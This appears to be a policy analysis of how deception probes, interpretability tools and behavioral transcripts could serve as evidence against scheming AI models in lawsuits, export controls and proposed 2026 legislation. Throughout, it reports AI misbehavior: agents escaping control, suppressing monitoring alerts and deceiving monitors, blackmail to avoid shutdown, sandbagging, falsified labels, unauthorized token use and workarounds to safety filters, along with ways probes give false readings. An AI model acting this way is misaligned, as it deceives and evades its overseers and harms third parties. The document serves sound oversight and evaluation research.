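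Internals evidence could still help a developer classify an incident. Suppose a model doing routine internal coding work switches off a monitoring alert. The transcript would show the interference, and a probe might help show whether the model meant to deceive anyone or made a mistake. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer could include a probe result among the reasons.

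SB 53 also gives large developers a confidential channel for summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their own models. A developer could include a probe result in such a summary even if the model had not misbehaved, but the result might have no consequences. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) notes that the statute does not define an adequate risk assessment, require particular tests, or forbid releasing a model that fails them. The public would probably not hear of the result, because the state's annual incident reports will contain only anonymized and aggregated information.

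The European Union also treats assessments and incidents differently. The safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks developers to send regulators a report on each of their most capable models. The developer must justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable and supply samples of inputs and outputs from its evaluations. A bad probe result could weaken that justification, and regulators could compare the result with the model's behavior in the samples. The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A probe reading with no such consequence would not count as a serious incident.

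### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by AI agents. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state therefore has to show that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards or endangered the public, but not that the attack meets the definition of a critical safety incident.

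The introduction to California's complaint against OpenAI relies on evidence of how the agents and the company behaved, and does not mention a probe or any similar tool. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. He also cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a further allegation that the models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior," and reports that Bonta pointed to OpenAI's discovery that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

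Bonta does not need to prove that any model was scheming, and he seems keen to avoid the subject. In the complaint, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," given what OpenAI knew about its models and its testing environment. OpenAI might even use evidence of scheming in its defense, by arguing that a model had hidden its aims too well for anyone to have foreseen the attack.

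A probe reading could also hurt a developer in a case like this. If staff had seen high deception scores before the company assured the public that its models were under control, the scores would help show what the company knew. They could do so even if the probe turned out to be wrong, since the question would be whether the company was warned and what it did in response.

OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. An attorney general who has trouble getting full records of a cyberattack would probably find it harder to get what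 an expert would need to check a probe, including the probe's training data and access to the model.

Outsiders can sometimes discover misbehavior without the developer's help. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies disclosed some escapes by agents only after independent researchers had found them. Although an attack leaves traces on the victim's computers, a model's activations leave none outside the developer's systems, so outsiders will learn of a worrying interpretability finding only if somebody at the company discloses it.

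### The export-control directive

The US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 without making its evidence public. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular business that it needs a license for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a license even to share its Mythos and Fable models with its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

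Anthropic said the directive cited "national security authorities," but the government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The public record therefore does not show whether officials acted on a transcript, a test of the models' capabilities, or something else. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that the department ended the restriction on June 30, after 18 days.

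The letter put the burden on Anthropic, which had to obtain a license or keep the models away from foreign users. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that this order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing for new models. The Commerce Department used export controls to impose a license requirement on one company anyway.

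Greenblatt expects strong and costly action to require evidence from behavior that many people can understand. The directive suggests an exception, since officials who already have the legal power to act may need to convince only a few colleagues. In principle, they could act on a probe reading that would never persuade the public. But the case doesn't support internals evidence in particular, because nobody outside the government knows what the officials saw. The same secrecy would let a government act on poor evidence, or for political reasons, without the public knowing.

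### What the 2026 bills would require

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would make it hard for the government to stop a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the government could act only if a model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through cyberattacks, biological weapons, or evading its developer's controls. An outside evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department could not halt the model itself and would have to ask a federal judge to do so.

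Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

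A probe result would almost certainly fail this test. Even a perfect probe would show only that a model was deceptive, and the government would still have to show how the deception could lead to a catastrophe and why the danger was imminent. A scheming model waiting for a better opportunity might not pose an imminent danger. The government would need evidence of a plan or an attempt, which would usually come from the model's behavior.

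A high bar can be defended. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Bullock as saying that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if they distrusted the executive branch, because a president could easily abuse those powers against a company he disliked. The June directive gives Anthropic a concrete reason for this worry. Hashim suggests that the company wrote the draft to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch." After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the wording that would override state laws.

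The original FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, also refers to an "imminent catastrophic risk." It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development on that ground, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could presumably act before persuading a judge, so this power would be easier to use than the one in Anthropic's draft. But an official would still have to explain why a probe reading implied an imminent catastrophe.

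*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two newer proposals that would require more of developers before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards set by the government and would place government evaluators inside the companies. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The SAFE AI Act would also create an emergency power for what Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, calls a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

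| Proposal | Ground for stopping a model | Likely result if the evidence is inconclusive | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A judge finds an imminent danger of catastrophe | Model stays in use | Leaked draft, with some revisions promised |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The commerce secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Model stays in use | In a House committee; Trahan is revising it |
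| MONITOR Act | The model lacks approval | Release waits | Proposed by Schiff, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | The model fails federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | Release probably waits | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |

A probe reading could affect a model's release under the MONITOR or SAFE AI proposals, because a regulator with the power to approve the release would not have to show that the model was scheming. It could treat an unexplained reading as a reason to ask for more tests, much as reviewers could during Anthropic's 24-hour check. The developer, which is best able to explain the reading, would then also have the strongest incentive to do so. However, a false alarm could delay a safe model, and a regulator that demanded an explanation of every odd reading might never approve anything.

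A review deadline can shift the burden back to the regulator. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model for dangerous capabilities, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. An interpretability reading that took three months to investigate would therefore come too late to affect the release.

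None of these proposals is law, and their terms may change. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but its emergency power would start almost immediately. Anthropic's position has also changed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on November 30 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would include independent testing and let the government block unsafe models.

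### Cost, competition and motive

Opponents of a restriction can argue that acting on the technical evidence would cost too much, without disputing the evidence itself. Trump wrote in September that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy." Technology groups complain about the cost of complying with different rules in different states. In the decision rule, these arguments raise C but do not change p, the probability that a model is scheming. They are therefore most effective when the evidence leaves p low or uncertain, as a single probe reading does.

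Supporters of regulation reply that someone will bear the cost of unsafe models in any case. In the complaint against OpenAI, California argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. Representative Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, says developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. Under her argument, the company would bear the cost of answering doubts.

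Another objection concerns international competition. Trump regards the AI industry as critical to America's position in the world, and the Associated Press reports that he has resisted anything that might hinder it. Amodei, who accepts part of this argument, favors slowing development but opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, replied that the country must ban systems "too powerful for humans to control." A disputed probe reading would not weaken the case for racing much, but strong evidence of scheming would, because a country gains little from being first to build a model it can't control.

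A legislature can deal with domestic competition more easily. A company that holds back a model on weak evidence may lose customers to a rival that ignores similar evidence. Schiff argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress should require independent monitors at every AI company. Such a rule would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, though it would not bind developers in China.

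Critics also question why AI companies issue warnings at all. Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. He did not name a motive, but warnings can advertise a company's product as powerful or help the company shape rules that smaller competitors will struggle to meet. Some safety advocates are suspicious too. Mowshowitz accused Anthropic's policy team of putting business interests ahead of safety in its draft bill. In the complaint, Bonta calls OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face attack "self-serving" because they encourage people to blame a rogue machine instead of the company that was testing it.

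A developer's motive affects how far outsiders can rely on evidence that only the developer can produce. With a probe reading, the developer chooses the tool, owns the model and can decide which readings to publish. Hugging Face, by contrast, could detect the attack on its own systems without trusting OpenAI. A warning can still be true when the motive behind it is suspicious, and Schiff, who says he is glad that the biggest AI companies want regulation, treats their warnings as a reason to act.

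Outsiders have more reason to believe a developer when its statement or action hurts its own interests. OpenAI's admission about losing control of its agents now appears in a lawsuit against it, which makes the admission hard to dismiss as marketing. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Such a delay is some evidence that the company believes its own warnings, but much weaker evidence that they are correct, because a sincere developer can still misread a probe.

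## How a probe result can be disputed

Suppose an outside auditor reports the raised probe scores from the planted-password test to a regulator, and the developer wants to keep its model on the market. The developer only has to give the regulator good reasons to doubt the probe, not show that the model is honest. Researchers who build and test probes have already published many such reasons.

### False alarms and missed cases

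*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Apollo Research, 2025) is the best-known test of a deception probe. The researchers paired simple factual statements with instructions to be either honest or dishonest, and trained a probe to distinguish the model's activations under the two instructions. They then tested the probe on more elaborate deception, such as a scenario in which a model acting as a trading bot can trade on inside information and lie about it to its boss. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, they reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses.

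The UK AI Security Institute later repeated the work. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) write that they could match Apollo's figures only by copying an apparent mistake in its published code. The probe judged each response by its average score, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual words and word fragments, pooled across all the harmless responses. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate on a role-play test from 96% to 73.2%.

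The correction only slightly weakens a positive reading. In the earlier worked example, a detection rate of 73.2% instead of 95% would lower the probability of scheming after a hit from 49% to about 43%. An opponent would do better to attack the false positive rate, because Apollo's 1% applies to ordinary chat, and the probe may fire much more often on unusual but innocent text.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a paper by the same institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a contest that shows how this can happen. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password, and the other three did not. A blue team had 160 hours of staff time to work out which models were underperforming on purpose. To win, it also had to present evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out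 of 7 for legibility.

The probes correctly flagged Cedar, whose deception scores were high across many tests and rose more consistently than any other model's. But the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. It put the chance that Cedar was sandbagging at 25%, and wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. It also put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each innocent model, though the rules of the game may have encouraged extreme estimates. Most of these mistakes came from reading transcripts and trying different prompts, so the game isn't an argument for behavioral evidence either.

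The blue team had reason to distrust the probes. The red team had trained Oak and an innocent model, Baobab, to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, because it had seen such habits trigger probes before. The habits triggered the probes again, and the blue team found no clean way to correct for them. Another innocent model, Maple, looked suspicious because the blue team had compared its scores with those from a small set of harmless conversations. When the researchers used a larger and more varied set after the game, Maple no longer looked suspicious.

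In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer greatly improved Cedar's test results, and the team raised its estimate for Cedar to 96%. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The game involved one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round, which is too few to give a general error rate for probes. But it shows that specialists may not be convinced by a correct reading, even when they are looking for what it indicates.

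An auditor can answer the charge of false alarms by measuring them on material close to the disputed case. For the planted passwords, that would mean running the probe on innocent models given the same passwords, and on harmless jobs that involve other people's credentials. More varied training data also helps. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes which failed when the style of the text changed worked well again after training on several styles, with an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles left out of training. The AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

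A probe with a good AUROC can still make many errors at the threshold that matters. In *AgentDecept*, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% threshold. A detector for a broader set of deceptive behaviors had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at a 2% threshold.

The auditor's choices also affect the result. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) attribute 70.6% of the variation in their probes' performance to the choice of instructions used in training. They recommend matching each probe to a specific kind of deception. Matching raised the AUROC by up to 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe, but the 0.108 gain comes from choosing the probes after seeing the results. An auditor who fixed the probe and the threshold before running the test could at least rebut the charge of picking the most alarming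 result.

### What the probe has learned to detect

A probe can separate deceptive examples from honest ones by using anything that differs between them. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about history worked perfectly on lies about geography and science. But every lie in the experiment followed an invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognize the game instead of the lies.

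von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts. They had three models answer factual questions either as ordinary assistants or in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the earlier probes they tried on one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But a probe could have done this by noticing the role-play instruction. When the researchers placed both answers after the same instruction, the AUROC of Apollo's main type of probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

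In another test, they asked a model for the sum of 7 and 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then showed it a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. On questions like this, all but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful. These probes seem to have learned partly to detect whether a model is following instructions, which usually accompanied honesty in their training examples. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which many lie detectors did badly when a model that had been told to be dishonest made true statements.

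A developer could dispute the password result by arguing that the probe partly detects disobedience. A model that comes across passwords it isn't supposed to use may represent the possibility of breaking a rule, even if it doesn't intend to break it, and the probe might fire for that reason.

Researchers can remove a shortcut once they know about it. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that included orders to give wrong answers. It scored 0.976 on the role-play test that Apollo's probe had failed. It was also perfect on the bracket test and two similar tests, though they had designed its training data with those tests in mind. There are probably other shortcuts. A probe designed by Cooney and colleagues was nearly perfect on the bracket test and the two similar tests when used on a different model, Gemma 4, but it scored only 0.171 on the role-play test. An auditor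 can rule out the shortcuts that people have thought of, but the developer's experts can keep suggesting new ones.

A probe may also respond to deception that a model is only reading about. *AgentDecept* took records of Gemini working as an agent and replayed them through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe on GLM's activations still picked out the runs in which Gemini had falsified something. Since GLM was deceiving nobody, the probe must have relied on signs of deception in the text. Such a probe can help people find suspicious transcripts, but it provides no independent evidence of what Gemini intended.

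SAE features have the same weakness, which is why Anthropic had to discard Mythos Preview transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. In a case that was harder to exclude, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model left the setting out but added a place where the user could put it back, with a comment explaining how. Features related to evasion, secrecy and policy violations became active, although the comment mentioned none of these. The verbalizer's descriptions, however, suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the model getting around a check but did not show that it thought this was wrong.

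Steering experiments can test what a feature does, and the results may not match its label. For example, strongly amplifying the "unsafe and risky code" feature suppressed Mythos Preview's search for credentials. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behavior more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. Anthropic explains this by saying that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is bad. On this account, a small increase brings the action to mind, and a large one triggers something like guilt.

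If that is right, a high reading could come shortly before either a violation or a refusal. A regulator who presented the reading as a sign of dangerous intent would have to explain why strengthening the same feature made the model behave better. Anthropic found a similarly puzzling effect with directions that represent emotions, where steering the model toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less.

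These experiments show that the features affect behavior. They give an auditor stronger evidence than a feature's label does, provided the auditor reports the results at each steering strength and limits the claim to the kind of task tested. Anthropic also found that a feature's effects often changed over the course of training, so a steering result from an early version of a model may not apply to the version on sale.

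### When the instruments disagree

Anthropic looked for unstated evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview using the activation verbalizer and a probe built from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without saying it was a test. Anthropic calls the probe "somewhat noisy" and found that its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. The verbalizer can also invent details, so a developer could reasonably doubt both tools.

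Even with a single tool, a developer and a critic can quote different but accurate results, depending on whether they count turns, conversations or investigations. After Anthropic removed scenarios that mentioned testing, about 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits showed evaluation awareness, mostly unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Unstated awareness appeared in about 29% of conversations and in most full investigations, which could include several conversations.

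Anthropic guards against invented details by looking for concepts that recur in the verbalizer's output, and it is more confident in cases that both tools flag. In one such case, a user of a fictional darknet shop asked the model to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test, but the verbalizer's output included the phrase "constructed dialogue for training or evaluation purposes."

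Agreement between the verbalizer and the probe is stronger evidence if it would rarely happen by chance. Anthropic gives four examples that the verbalizer flagged and that also ranked in the top 5% of the probe's readings. If the two tools were independent, about one in twenty of the verbalizer's hits would still fall in that top 5%. Anthropic doesn't report the actual overlap, so the examples can't show that the tools agree more often than this. Both tools also read the same model's activations, so a misleading pattern there could cause errors in both.

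A comparison with ordinary use provides better support. In 465 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, the verbalizer's output suggested evaluation awareness in only seven of about 2,700 model turns, or about 0.3%, so it evidently doesn't describe everything as a test. But coding sessions are much less dramatic than a request for uranium, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real high-stakes conversations.

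Steering provides another control. In an earlier version of the model, Anthropic suppressed three directions related to being tested or watched. For comparison, it steered with directions built from pairs of sentences unrelated to alignment, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Suppressing the test-related directions made the model mention evaluation less often and behave somewhat worse. The unrelated directions had smaller effects or no statistically clear effect. This is good evidence that the model's awareness of being tested improved its behavior a little.

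These results are much weaker evidence of hidden deception. The largest change was in the model's willingness to help people misuse it, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even after steering. An auditor could use the results to argue that ordinary tests made the model look better than it was, but not that the model was scheming.

### No confirmed schemer to test on

Nobody has confirmed that any model schemes naturally, so researchers test probes on models they have instructed or trained to deceive. A developer can argue that a probe's success on those models doesn't show that it works in the disputed case. Smith and colleagues give the fullest account of why examples of deception are hard to label.

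Their first difficulty is that an action can mislead without any intention to mislead. A stick insect fools predators just by its shape. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out because whining has previously led to play in the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and of these three, only the bluff is strategic deception. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that was trained to summarize loan applications and rewarded for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have just picked up a habit, and we can't tell which from the summaries alone.

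Role-play can also make a result ambiguous. In one test of honesty, the prompt tells the model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a thriller, describing its rigid posture before assuring the president that all was well. The test counts this as dishonest, but the model may have thought it was writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

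A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini actually believed about its identity. If so, a test that labeled "I am Qwen" as a lie would penalize a probe for correctly not flagging it.

An observer can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because the observer knows roughly what it wants. A language model's wants are as uncertain as its beliefs, so several combinations of the two can explain the same behavior. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by changing the situation and seeing whether the model adapts, but this is slow, and a model may treat the changed prompt as another cue to role-play.

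Cooney and colleagues tried to build clearer examples. They trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief, reason about it in the chain of thought, and deny it when asked. One model's hidden belief was that its user was a woman. When the user asked it to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it used feminine forms, but when the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it replied that it did not know.

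The detectors did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, on which guessing scores 50%. The median for Apollo's type of probe fell from 85% to 52%. A new probe, which reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 81% to 65%. Another AI model that read the transcripts, including the chain of thought, scored 82%. It had an advantage because the researchers had discarded responses whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden beliefs.

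That advantage points to a problem with every test of this kind. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first find out what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their test cases therefore include only lies that someone can already detect. They would not include lies by a scheming model that never revealed its aims in any setting.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one of several auditing tools, even if it responds to misbehavior in general. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach. A detector that fulfilled only the weak hope could support a regulator's call for more tests, but a regulator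 who had to prove that a model was scheming would need something close to the strong one.

There is some reason to expect detection to improve. Across 31 open-weight models (which anyone can download), all four detectors worked better on more capable models, at least for lies the models had been told to tell. Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple deception might also work on strategic deception. But they argue that researchers can't currently check this, and that developers will need such evidence before they take costly steps such as pausing a deployment.

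### Methods that specialists still dispute

A developer's expert could add that interpretability researchers disagree about their own tools, with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as the clearest example. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in kinds of user prompts absent from the detector's training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, and the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

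In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly report that SAEs at first seemed good at tasks such as finding spurious correlations and spotting poor data, but simple methods without SAEs did about as well. They write in an informal summary, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that they wanted SAEs to win and that promising results repeatedly misled them. The improvement disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong simple alternative.

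These results are less damaging to probes than they may sound. Even after its negative result, the DeepMind team was impressed by linear probes, which it found very effective and light on compute. A finding that appears in both a probe and an SAE feature would also be safer than one that depends on a single method, because it could still hold if either method proved unreliable.

The history of SAEs suggests that an auditor should show that any internal finding adds something to what a simpler method would reveal. For the planted passwords, the auditor might compare the probe with a search for words such as "password" and "server," or with another AI model reading the transcript. If either picked out the same cases as the probe, the developer could fairly say that the probe had added nothing. DeepMind's team has moved in this direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025)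 argues for judging methods by how well they do on concrete tasks, and cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where simple steering worked better than more complex techniques.

### Who can repeat the measurement

Cooney and colleagues could find the mistake in Apollo's threshold because Apollo had published its code and researchers could run the method on open-weight models. Outsiders usually can't run probes on a leading company's model because the company keeps the weights private. They therefore can't check a probe reading that the developer publishes, and they can't easily produce one that the developer wouldn't welcome.

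Access is limited even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Companies have some legitimate reasons to limit access, which can expose trade secrets and users' private data.

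An outsider may not need the full weights to test a lie detector. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on four open-weight models while varying how much of each model the auditor could see. Access to one hidden layer, a stage of the computation between input and output, accounted for most of the improvement in lie detection. Further layers added little and did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies. A developer might therefore be able to give outsiders recorded activations from one layer to train and test their own probes.

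The outsiders would still have to trust that the recordings were genuine. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive in catching the substitution, and the early layers, those furthest from the output, helped most. The experiment used small classifiers, not language models. If the result holds for larger systems, an auditor with limited access might need deep access to be sure that what the developer provides is genuine.

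## How a transcript can be disputed

A regulator can read a transcript without the model's weights or an expert to interpret a score. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. The model looked through a running service's settings, found a secret access token and used it to read Slack messages, although the user had not clearly allowed this. Readers without technical training can see the problem, and a lawyer or journalist can quote the lines that show it.

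People can also check many transcripts against records the developer does not control. If a model used a stolen token to read a real company's messages, the company's access logs would probably show it. A developer that claimed people had misread the transcript would also have to explain the logs.

The Slack example had no such logs, because it came from a simulation. OpenAI took the openings of its own staff's real coding tasks, had Astra produce the next turn, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI attributes most misbehavior of this kind to eagerness to finish the task and a loose reading of what users allow. The transcript is good evidence of what the model did in the simulation, but people can still disagree about why, and about whether it would do the same with a real company's messages.

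### Contrived scenarios and role-play

A common objection to an alarming test result is that the testers contrived the scenario. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, a model handled email for a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and leading models from other developers often did the same. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and said it had seen no such behavior in real use.

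Critics objected that an inbox revealing both an affair and a deadline resembled the setup of a thriller, so the model may just have continued the story in the obvious way. This suspicion was easier to believe because the test's stated purpose was to produce visceral results for policymakers.

Anthropic tested part of the objection by instructing Claude Opus 4 to decide whether its situation was real. The model used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. If it had been acting for the testers, blackmail should have been at least as common in the runs it labeled a test. But writing that a scenario is real could itself be part of the role, so the result doesn't settle the question.

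*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, made a broader criticism. It compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some researchers credited apes with language because of striking anecdotes, but a closer study of a chimpanzee named Nim suggested that he was mostly copying his teachers. The paper found similar faults in work on scheming, which often relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and described models in terms of human wants and beliefs without good reason.

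Better experiments can answer much of this. OpenAI's card includes a test by Apollo Research in which Astra labeled data for a simulated study of AI models' welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In 20,000 control runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified no labels. At the original rate, about 34 of the control runs would have contained false labels, so chance can't explain the difference. The false labels evidently depended on something in the prompt, which a single bad run could not have shown. The extra text may have changed the model's view of the consequences or just reminded it to be accurate.

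Simple counts like these can still be misreported in public argument. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. A critical post, *OpenAI’s Astra alignment claims are dubious*, gives the figure as 0.36%, which makes Sol's rate look about twice Astra's instead of about 200 times as high. Any reader can correct this error by opening the system card, but it took other specialists to find the mistake in Apollo's probe threshold.

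The UK AI Security Institute has also varied its scenarios to see what drives the behavior. It gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside its task, such as inventing identities to win the trust of software developers. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI could fairly argue that unclear instructions explain most of these attacks, but not the two that occurred under the more explicit instructions.

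Astra often considered in its chain of thought that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. The institute notes that the test is much weaker evidence about the real world if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation. But the institute also cites earlier security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted outside their limits. These incidents are the best reply to the role-play objection, because a model that will attack anything it takes for a game is dangerous whenever it mistakes something real for one.

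### When the model behaves well

Developers also use transcripts as reassurance, and evaluation awareness weakens those transcripts most. It does less to excuse a model that misbehaves anyway.

Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, with access to its chain of thought for two of them. In 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, Astra stated that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the maximum setting. Given these rates and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned.

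The same doubt applies to OpenAI's most striking result in Astra's favor. ExploitGym is a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes Greenblatt as saying that such drops to around zero suggest "whack-a-mole" with particular behaviors rather than fixing the drives behind them. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this test, and accepts that a zero score does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

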